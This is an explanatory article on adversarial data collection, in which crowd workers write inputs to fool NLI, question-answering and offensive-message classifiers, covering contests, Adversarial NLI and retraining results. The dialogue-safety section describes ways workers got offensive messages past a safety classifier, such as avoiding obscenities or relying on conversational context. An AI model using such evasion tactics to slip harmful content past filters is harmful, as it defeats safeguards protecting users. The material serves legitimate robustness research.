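# Training models on examples that people write to fool them

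## What does it mean to collect training data by trying to fool a model?

Adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets in which people write inputs meant to make a particular model answer wrongly. Other people check that the intended answers are correct, and researchers then use the examples to train the next model, to test it, or both. The practice developed in research on language understanding in the late 2010s. Chatbot developers later adopted a version in which people converse with a model and try to get it to give harmful replies. Researchers and developers hope that a model trained on its own mistakes will make fewer of them. Much of the research is about whether that happens or whether the model just makes different mistakes.

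*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) defines adversarial data collection as a process in which people interact with a live model while writing examples. A writer submits an example, sees the model's answer, and tries again. This model is called the model in the loop. In standard data collection, people write examples for the same task without interacting with a model. Adversarial collection is called dynamic when researchers retrain the model on the new examples and then have writers try to fool the improved version. Each cycle of writing, checking and retraining is called a round.

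### The task and the data

The models learn from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer. Researchers fit the model to one part of a dataset, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another part, the test set, which played no role in the fitting. They use a smaller development set to make choices along the way. Since about 2018, they have usually started with a model already trained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a modest labelled set for one task. In the early studies, the model that people try to fool is usually BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019.

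A common task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large NLI dataset, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same method on ten genres of written and spoken English to build MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its training set leaves out five of the genres to test how well models handle unfamiliar kinds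 of text.

### One example from start to finish

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of dynamic collection on this task. They published a few of the items with a record of how each was collected, including one about weapons from the second round.

The writer, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, received a Wikipedia passage and a target label, contradiction. The passage explains that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. The writer had to produce a sentence that the passage makes false but that the model would label as something other than contradiction. The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," and the model labeled it entailment. The interface showed the model's probability for each label, so the writer could see the error immediately.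 If the model had labeled the sentence correctly, the writer would have kept trying with the same passage and label, up to ten times in that round.

The writer then had to say why the model had gone wrong, and noted that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged. (This explains why the label is right. It doesn't really explain the model's error.)

Two other workers then judge the pair. The example stands if both agree with the writer, and otherwise a third worker breaks the tie. The recorded votes are contradiction, neutral and contradiction, so the example passed two to one, and the writer earned a bonus for a hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check. The neutral vote is understandable, because the passage doesn't explicitly say that a melee weapon is useless at a distance. A reader has to infer it from the contrast, and the linguist who annotated the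 item tagged that inference as tricky.

The item ended up in the development set, which, like the test set, contains only confirmed errors of the model. The training set also contains attempts that the model answered correctly, whose labels nobody verified. The verified error rate, a common measure of how hard a model is to fool, is the share of all the writers' submissions that are confirmed errors.

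Word overlap plausibly misled the model, though nobody established this. Every content word of the hypothesis except "good" occurs in the passage, and in SNLI, on which this model had trained, such overlap makes entailment more likely. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others.

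### When is an answer wrong?

With three labels, a miss is a miss. Extractive question answering, the other task that recurs in this literature, needs a rule. Here the model answers a question by selecting a span of words in a passage. The standard dataset is SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, assembled from 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. They scored answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match counts the answers that agree with a reference answer word for word. F1 gives credit for partial overlap:

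$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer and *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that the model supplied. Suppose that the reference is "New York" and the model selects "New York City". Exact match is zero. But *P* is 2/3 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.8.

In adversarial collection, a writer shouldn't get credit for fooling the model when its answer only has one harmless extra word. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) therefore counted any answer with an F1 above 40% as a win for the model, and Kaushik and Kiela's team later adopted the same threshold. The threshold is a judgement call that affects the data, because a half-right answer may not count as a failure.

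### Shortcuts, and why a person might find them

Researchers collect data this way because a good test score can overstate a model's ability. Crowd workers who must quickly write thousands of sentences fall into habits that leave patterns in the data. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts and measured them by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the task is to judge how a hypothesis relates to its premise, the classifier labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly without seeing the premises, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MNLI it labelled about 53% correctly, compared with 35% for guessing the most common label.

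The cues were ordinary words. To write a false sentence, workers often negated something, so "nobody", "no" and "never" pointed to contradiction. When they needed a sentence that was only possibly true, they added a purpose or a reason, so "because" pointed to neutral. Some habits may go back to the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment; "outdoors" and "animal" were both among the strongest entailment cues.

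Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into the examples the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best full NLI model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. One would expect such a gap if the model used the artifacts, but it isn't proof, since the second group could also be harder for other reasons.

Artifacts persist in NLI data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction cues for a hypothesis-only model, much the same words as eight years earlier. Artifacts also appear in data written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on such data, and that a classifier trained on one of these datasets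 transfers better to the others than to SNLI.

A person who sees a model's answers while writing examples can expose shortcuts that an ordinary test set misses. The same writing habits shape the training and test sets, so a shortcut learned from one also works on the other. Suppose a model has learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Given a caption about two dogs running through a field, a writer tries "The dogs are not asleep." The caption entails this sentence, but the model answers "contradiction." The writer notices and writes more sentences like it. Once the training set contains enough of them, "not" no longer predicts the label, and the model has to find a better basis for its answers. Nie and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people can use any remaining bias to fool the model, and that each success provides a training example against that bias. *Analyzing Dynamic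 Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) considers the limit of this process, where many rounds against ever better models would cover most of what the task involves.

This argument has a gap, however, because writers may find an oddity of the one model they are working with rather than the shortcut that matters. The new examples can also overcorrect. If nearly every new sentence with "not" is an entailment, "not" becomes a cue for entailment instead of contradiction.

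### What the practice is not

Several neighbouring methods share the vocabulary, and the word "adversarial" in particular does a lot of different jobs.

In much of machine learning, an adversarial example is an existing input that a program, or sometimes a person, has altered so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. One such change is adding a distracting sentence to a SQuAD passage. A program is limited to kinds of changes that reliably preserve the label. A human writer composes a new input and can use idiom, arithmetic or knowledge of the world, but other people then need to confirm the label.

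Adversarial filtering removes examples from a finished dataset instead of having people write new ones. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such algorithm, AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the dataset, records how often they predict each left-out example correctly, deletes the most predictable examples and repeats. Applied to SNLI, it kept 182,000 of 550,000 training pairs, and a strong model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Models trained on the filtered pairs did better on several tests from other sources and slightly worse on a few. But filtering can't add missing examples, such as an entailment containing "not" if no one wrote one. Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" creates a new artifact, because the word then appears mostly in the other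 two classes.

Active learning also uses a model to choose training data, but the inputs come from an existing unlabelled pool. People label the selected inputs, which are typically those with the least certain predictions. Bartolo and colleagues call the resemblance superficial because their writers invent the inputs and can probe the model for weaknesses as they write.

The most similar method is minimal editing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers change an existing example just enough for a different label to apply. One worker changed the label of "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" from neutral to entailment by removing the mention of camping. The two versions share almost all their words, so most accidental cues appear under both labels and no longer help predict either.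 A hypothesis-only model trained on originals and edits together did little better than chance. The workers were told to make the new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid needless changes. They were not told to fool a model, although Nie and colleagues describe the edits as attempts to break the model.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the experts who designed a dataset make similar edits to its test set, deliberately without a model in the process. They worry that writers who see a model's outputs will drift towards that model's quirks. This is the main objection in principle to adversarial collection, and it applies to training data as much as to tests.

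### Robust against what?

Advocates of the practice usually claim that it makes models more robust. Kaushik and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can make a classifier robust to every change in its data. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify what the model is robust to, and studies of adversarial collection have used the word for robustness to three different things.

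Robustness to the same kind of written attack is the easiest effect to measure. Researchers set aside some of the adversarial examples and test the new model on them. Before-and-after comparisons on these examples can mislead, because the examples are ones that an earlier model got wrong. The BERT model that writers attacked in the first round of Adversarial NLI scores exactly zero on that round's test set, which was selected from its errors, so almost any other model will look like an improvement. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, which guards against a model that has merely learned the style of particular people, but those writers were also attacking the old model.

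Robustness to new human attackers is harder to achieve, because people can look for weaknesses that retraining didn't fix. Researchers measure it by asking writers to try to fool the retrained model and recording how often they succeed. The success rate also depends on who the writers are and which passages they get, so a drop is evidence of a better model only if the writers and passages stay about the same.

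Robustness can also mean performing well on ordinary data from other sources, which nobody wrote to fool a model. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with twelve existing question-answering datasets, and Wallace and colleagues had NLI researchers write a thousand new examples without reference to a model. This sense of robustness may matter most for a system that ordinary people will use. Adversarial collection also influences it least directly, because the writers look for examples the model gets wrong, and nothing ensures that these resemble the questions people normally ask.

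## How did contests between builders and breakers begin the practice?

The contest format came from computer security. Most contests in that field rewarded people for breaking into systems or patching them. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest designed to reward people for building secure systems as well. It had three phases of about two weeks each. Small teams first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a log for an art gallery's security system that an intruder could neither read nor alter. Teams then downloaded one another's source code and submitted test cases that exposed defects. Finally, the builders repaired their programs.

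Builders earned points for correct and efficient programs and lost points for each distinct bug. If a required test was worth *M* points, builders lost *M*/2 for an ordinary bug, *M* for a crash that violated memory safety and 2*M* for a security flaw. Breakers gained the points that builders lost, but teams that found the same bug split them, so an obscure bug earned a team more than an obvious one. A cap on the number of test cases against each program encouraged breakers to look at many programs.

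The organisers automated most of the judging. They wrote a reference program, and a test case for an ordinary bug counted only if the reference program passed it and the attacked program failed. In the largest contest of 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, of which the software rejected 15,314. Builders then showed that 375 fixes resolved 2,252 of the rest. The three contests of that year drew 116 teams. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, raised the total to 156. In both versions, breakers who had also built a qualifying program were better at finding security bugs.

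Language researchers adopted the rival roles, the demand for concrete test cases and the idea of paying attackers by results. They couldn't use a reference program, because no program can give the right answer for every sentence, so people have to check the labels. Repairing a model also differs from repairing a program. A programmer can find the faulty line and change it, and the contest organisers could trace thousands of failures to a few hundred mistakes. Researchers usually repair a trained model by adding examples and retraining it, without knowing whether two sentences fooled it for the same reason.

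### The language edition of 2017

According to the organisers' page, *Build It, Break It The Language Edition*, the language version of the contest began with a panel discussion at a 2016 workshop. The moderator, Chris Dyer, claimed that he could write an example to defeat any linguistically naive model, and most of the panel agreed. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the shared task that followed, a competition in which every team works on the same problem with the same data.

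Builders and breakers competed on two tasks. In sentiment analysis, a system decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In the other task, a system reads a sentence and a question about one of its verbs, such as "Who beat someone?", and selects the words that answer it. Builders developed their systems and submitted predictions on some ordinary sentences. Breakers saw these predictions but couldn't query the systems, and they had one week to write their attacks, according to the published timetable.

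Each attack was a minimal pair, made up of a sentence from a supplied list and a slightly altered copy. A breaker might pair "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a crude system might treat "mad" as a negative word. In the question task, breakers could change the sentence but not the question. They might replace "by beating St Vincents" with "when they beat St Vincents", hoping the system would answer "they" instead of naming the team. A pair broke a system if it got exactly one of the two sentences right. Since the sentences differed so little, the organisers hoped to trace each failure to a specific cause.

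Breaker *j*, who submitted a set of pairs *D<sub>j</sub>*, received the score

$$\text{score}(j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\frac{b_{ij}}{|D_j|}$$

where *N* is the number of systems, *a<sub>i</sub>* is system *i*'s accuracy on the ordinary sentences and *b<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of the breaker's pairs that broke it. Breaking 40 pairs out of 100 on a system with 80% accuracy would contribute 0.32 to the average, and breaking the same number on a system with 60% accuracy would contribute 0.24. Builders received two scores, an average F score over all the sentences and the percentage of pairs that broke their system. The percentage has an odd property, because a system that got both sentences wrong counted as unbroken.

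Few teams took part. Outsiders entered three sentiment systems, the organisers added three more, and four teams attacked them. No outsiders built a system for the question task, and only one team attacked what the organisers had built for it, so Ettinger and colleagues concentrated on the sentiment results.

Breakers from Utrecht University scored 31.17% and those from Ohio State University scored 28.66%, both using a range of linguistically motivated edits. The other two teams generated their edits with neural networks, then supervised or selected the output by hand. They scored 19.28% and 7.48%. The builders' results were close, with their systems breaking on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. A system based on single words and word pairs had the highest average F score, 0.528. Its author had entered it as a naive baseline called Strawman.

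Most of the successful pairs broke several systems at once. The Ohio State team changed a review's description of a film from "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace" to "just willing enough". The breakers labelled the new sentence positive, but all six systems still labelled it negative. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that these systems cannot handle the effect of "just ... enough". They may be right, but the sentence also calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so a human reader could easily label it negative too.

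The organisers themselves found some of the labels questionable, and recommended that outsiders check at least the disputed ones. They also wanted a stricter definition of a minimal pair, because some breakers had rewritten their sentences heavily, and they suggested letting breakers write pairs from scratch. To attract more teams, they proposed a longer timetable, anonymous entries for builders who didn't want their work broken in public, and adding a breaking phase to an existing competition. The contest had no repair phase, so it gave no evidence about training.

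### Other ways to reward an attacker

Researchers had paid people to find a model's mistakes some years earlier. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) worked with classifiers that flagged hate speech and adult content on web pages so that advertisers could avoid them. Checking pages at random is a very slow way to find the ones such a classifier misses. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, an inspector has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

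They therefore paid Mechanical Turk workers to find misclassified pages, and had to redesign the task several times. At first the workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed them the classifier's decision immediately, many submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid up to 50 cents for a page, with the most for errors the classifier had made with full confidence.

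Under these rules, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate speech classifier, compared with 9% when the researchers sampled pages evenly across the classifier's range of confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. Attenberg and colleagues didn't retrain either classifier, and they warned that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can ruin it. They did train new classifiers separately on the errors from each source. A classifier trained on the errors the workers found was of little use on the errors from the sample, and vice versa. This is early evidence that training on the errors attackers find may do little to fix the errors that ordinary checking finds.

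Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, rewarded workers for teaching a model instead of fooling it, in a procedure called Mechanical Turker Descent. Thirty workers at a time wrote commands for a dragon in a text adventure game and listed the actions the dragon should take in response. In each of five rounds, the researchers trained a separate model for each worker on that worker's examples and a shared pool. They scored each model mainly on examples the other workers had written, gave the top scorers a bonus, and then added everyone's examples to the pool. Workers had little reason to submit examples that were too easy or too hard, because neither would improve their model.

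The resulting model carried out 41.8% of the test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on data that cost the same but came from workers who received a flat fee and no feedback. Telling workers how the model did on their examples explains only a small part of this gain, so most of it seems to come from the competition itself. When competing workers wrote exactly ten examples per round, accuracy was 40.2% if they learned whether the current model already handled each example, and 38.6% if they didn't. The gain also depended on who wrote the test examples. The model trained on data from the ten-example competition led the flat-fee model by 7.5 points on examples from that competition, but by only 1.7 points on examples from the flat-fee workers.

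In *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), the attackers were 115 people who write questions for Quizbowl, a quiz in which clues go from hard to easy and players interrupt when they know the answer. An interface showed them a system's top five guesses and highlighted the words behind its top guess. In one example, a writer starts a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system answers correctly. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaces the name with a description of him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system guesses Chopin.

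The writers produced 1,213 questions. In a trial with sixty of them, human players answered 89.7% correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a neural model that the questions had not been written to fool fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the first round's questions. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the adversarial ones.

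Questions written to fool a search system, which relies on matching words, also fooled neural networks, but questions written to fool a neural network hardly affected the search system. So some of the weaknesses writers find are specific to the model they are trying to fool. The researchers used the questions as a test and did not report retraining any models on them.

In 2019, FEVER 2.0 added a breaking phase to an existing fact-checking competition. Systems had to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information, and to supply evidence for the first two verdicts. Under the rules described in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), breakers submitted a limited number of claims, balanced across the three verdicts, and the organisers checked each claim by hand before running it on every system. A breaker's score, called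 potency, was one minus the systems' average score on that breaker's claims.

The claims could come from people or programs, according to *TMLab* (2019), a breaker's account. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) reports that the winning breakers used a language model, whereas hand-made attacks had done best two years earlier. *The FEVER2.0 Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that every system lost points under attack. In a repair phase, teams could use the breakers' claims to improve the systems.

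### Retraining a model and attacking it again

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers try to fool a classifier that labels messages as offensive or safe. They retrained the classifier on the messages that fooled it, then had workers try again. They told workers to treat a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The first classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

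Workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. They could score up to five points per session and had two attempts at each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them together with the Wikipedia comments, and repeated the process twice. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no classifier. For every offensive message in both collections, the researchers added nine safe messages from ordinary chat.

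The table gives each classifier's F1 on offensive messages. The formula is the same as for question answering, but here *P* (precision) is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and *R* (recall) is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. As in Adversarial NLI, the zeros are by design, because the offensive messages in those test sets had already fooled that classifier.

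| Test messages | Original | Trained on standard data | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard collection | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

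Training on standard data helped a good deal against first-round attacks but very little against third-round ones, where the resulting classifier scored 13.7 and the final adversarially trained classifier scored 59.9. On both tests of messages that nobody had written to fool a classifier, the adversarially trained classifier scored about four points lower than the one trained on standard data.

The classifier trained on adversarial messages did worse on the standard messages because it flagged more harmless ones. It caught 92% of the offensive messages, compared with 85% for the classifier trained on standard data, but 23% of the messages it flagged were harmless, compared with 9%. This is probably because the adversarial messages look much like ordinary conversation, and nobody was collecting harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged. *Beat the Machine* had paid people for finding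 both false alarms and misses.

The adversarial tests are also small and close to the training data. Each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages, so the final classifier's recall of 50% in round three means it caught 50. These messages come from the same collection as that round's training messages, and their writers were attacking the same classifiers. The workers' own success is better evidence, because in each new round they attacked a classifier that had already been trained on the previous attacks.

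The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Workers in the later rounds also had to fool the original classifier, but this hardly affected their scores, since fewer than 1% of messages in each of those rounds got past the newest classifier but not the original one. The share of messages that got past the newest classifier fell from 74% to about 32% and then 19%. Weaker attackers don't explain the drop, because the original classifier missed about 83% of third-round messages, up from 74% in the first round. Retraining made the classifier harder to fool, at least for people trying the same thing.

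The attackers also changed how they wrote. Words from a list of common obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third. One attacker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the standard messages, 5.8% of the first round and 9.8% of the third. People also read 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 11% of the standard messages and 19% of the adversarial ones, negation in 12% and 23%, and dependence on knowledge of the world in 8% and 14%. With samples this small, these percentages are rough.

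In a fourth round, the researchers instead showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply that would get past the classifiers, which still judged each message on its own. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but offensive as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?" The average score went back up to 2.89, although the workers were attacking the strongest classifier so far.

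Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies and trained new classifiers on them. The best one received the earlier conversation as a separate segment of its input and reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for the same design without the conversation. So part of the remedy was to give the classifier context that more single messages could not have supplied.

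## How do repeated rounds of collection work, and what did Adversarial NLI show?

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) applied the dialogue-safety study's cycle of attack and retraining to natural language inference. Emily Dinan and Jason Weston worked on both studies. Nie and colleagues collected 162,865 training examples over three rounds, compared with a few thousand offensive messages in the dialogue study, plus 3,200 examples each for development and testing.

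### What happens to a submission

Writers saw the target labels in everyday wording. The new sentence had to be "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. They had five tries to fool the model in the first round and ten in the later ones. Each submission then went one of four ways:

| Outcome | Destination |
|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | Training set, with no check of the label |
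| The model erred, and two verifiers agreed with the writer | Training, development or test set |
| The model erred, and two verifiers agreed on a different label | Training set |
| The model erred, and no label won two verifiers' votes | Discarded |

Few of the training examples are confirmed model errors. Over the three rounds, roughly 16,000 submissions (9.52%) were confirmed errors, about half of the apparent ones. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of these, so the rest make up only about 6% of the training set. Most of the other training examples are attempts that the model labelled correctly.

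Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of confirmed errors and unchecked examples. The confirmed errors helped much more, and in the later rounds a model trained only on unchecked examples did no better than chance. The comparison slightly favors the confirmed errors, since the test examples were all confirmed errors too.

In the first round, the writers tried to fool a single BERT model. A writer who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it repeatedly, so for rounds 2 and 3 the team trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds, which made each copy slightly different. The system picked one copy at random for each turn. A trick then works regularly only if most of the copies share the weakness. But all the copies had the same design and training data, so this doesn't protect against weaknesses of RoBERTa in general.

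### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, an older NLI dataset |
| Number of passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
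| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

The verified error rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but retraining on round 1's examples can't account for the whole drop. The team also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, added the FEVER fact-checking data and raised the number of tries from five to ten. The extra tries lower the error rate because a writer who keeps failing adds more unsuccessful submissions to the count. Even without adversarial data, a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER labels 54.0% of round 1's test set correctly.

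The change from round 2 to round 3 is easier to interpret, because the type of model and the number of tries stayed the same. The writers' overall success rate rose slightly, probably because round 3 added new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. If the writers were equally skilled in both rounds, retraining with another 45,460 examples made attacks on the same kind of text about a seventh less successful.

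### A test set made of one model's failures

Scores on ANLI's test sets exaggerate both how badly the attacked model does and how much retraining improves it. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of sentence right half the time, more or less by luck. The test set will contain only the sentences it got wrong, and almost any other model will get some of those right without having learned anything new.

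The RoBERTa models score 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, where guessing would give 33%. Unlike BERT on round 1, they score above zero, because each example only had to fool the one copy of the model that the system had picked. Nie and colleagues reasonably take the low scores as a sign that the writers found weaknesses the copies share.

A model that the writers were not attacking gives a fairer measure of what the new data adds. This table shows test accuracy before and after adding the round's own training examples:

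| Test set | Attacked model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT: 0 → 44.2% | RoBERTa: 54.0 → 68.7% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa: 19.3 → 44.3% | BERT: 32.6 → 45.2% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa: 20.4 → 44.4% | BERT: 33.4 → 46.1% |

The attacked model gained 44 points in round 1 and about 25 in each later round. The other model gained 12 to 15 points every round, which is a real improvement. So roughly half of the attacked model's apparent improvement in rounds 2 and 3, and more in round 1, comes from its artificially low starting point. This estimate is rough because BERT and RoBERTa may not learn equally well from the same examples.

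Training on round 1's examples helped BERT little, if at all, on later rounds. BERT is again the better case because it was not the adversary in rounds 2 and 3. Adding round 1's examples to its SNLI and MNLI training data raised its accuracy from 0 to 44.2% on round 1, but only from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3. The results on rounds 2 and 3 are still no better than guessing, and with about a thousand examples in each test set, even the round 2 increase could be due to chance.

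The model appears to have learned only to resist the old attacks, but its score also reflects how round 2's examples were selected. The RoBERTa models that writers attacked in round 2 had already trained on round 1's examples. If that training taught them to handle a certain kind of sentence, the writers will have found few errors of that kind, and round 2's test set will contain few such examples. A model that learned the same lesson from round 1 therefore gets little credit for it on this test. The figures do show that round 1's data does little to fix the errors that remain after that round.

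Training on examples from later rounds helped models on earlier rounds. Adding round 2's examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on round 1 from 44.2% to 57.3%, perhaps partly because round 2 had nearly three times as many examples as round 1.

### Swapping ordinary data for adversarial data

Adding 160,000 examples of any kind might improve a model, so Nie and colleagues also tested ANLI while keeping the amount of training data constant. They started with the full SNLI and MNLI training sets, about 943,000 pairs, and replaced some of the pairs with an equal number from ANLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on the ANLI development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for round one, from 24.8% to 42.4% for round two, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for round three. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than 0.1 points. A similar comparison with less training data gave much the same result, with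 changes of up to half a point on SNLI and MNLI.

So the swap didn't hurt performance on the ordinary tests. The team also concludes that adversarial data is more efficient than normally collected data, which is harder to establish from this comparison. SNLI's premises are single photo captions, whereas ANLI's are passages of several sentences, mostly from sources that SNLI and MNLI don't use. No control group wrote about the same passages without a model, so some of the gain may come from training on this kind of text rather than from the adversarial method.

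Tests that weren't written to fool RoBERTa avoid the selection problem. Other researchers had used rules to build a set of stress tests for NLI models, each aimed at one difficulty, such as antonyms, numbers, negation or spelling mistakes. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to RoBERTa's other training data, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on the numerical test and by 4 to 5 points on the two versions of the antonym test. Accuracy on the other tests changed by no more than 0.6 points. It rose by at most 0.3 points on negation and fell slightly on word overlap, although Nie and colleagues list both among the tests on which ANLI helps.

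The attackers' examples were supposed to stop the model from relying on words such as "not", but after three rounds it still got only about 62% of the negation test right.

### What a model can do without the premise

A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scores 71.8% on SNLI, but only 29% to 33% on the three ANLI rounds. The old artifacts are no use there. When the hypothesis-only model trains on ANLI as well, it finds some new ones:

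| Trained on all the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |

In rounds 2 and 3, access to the passage adds less than three points of accuracy. Either these test sets are extremely hard or the training data is poor. Nie and colleagues argue that the test sets are hard, because a RoBERTa trained only on ANLI reaches 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Their argument seems right, although RoBERTa is also the stronger model. But it does not explain how the full model rose from around 20% to between 44% and 49% on these two rounds. Most of that gain could have come from learning how ANLI's writers tend to phrase things.

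The results for the test-only writers point weakly in the same direction. Before training on any ANLI data, BERT scored 19.9% on their examples and 19.8% on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their examples and 50.5% on the whole test. RoBERTa's scores after training were 49.7% and 53.7%. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible. The gaps are small, but they appear only after a model has trained on the other writers' examples, as one would expect if it had learned some of those writers' habits.

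### Did the writers change their tricks?

If retraining fixes a weakness, writers should have to find another one. The team tested this by labelling 500 development examples from each round by the kind of inference involved. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, mattered in 38% of the examples in round 1 and 32% in round 2. For round 3, the paper gives 10% in its table and 17% in its text, and the average in the table fits 10%.

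A later count, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), is closer to the higher figure. Numbers mattered in 40.8%, 38.5% and 20.3% of the examples in the first, second and third rounds. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development examples under a more detailed scheme, and disagreed with the official answer in 2% to 3% of cases. A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad categories.

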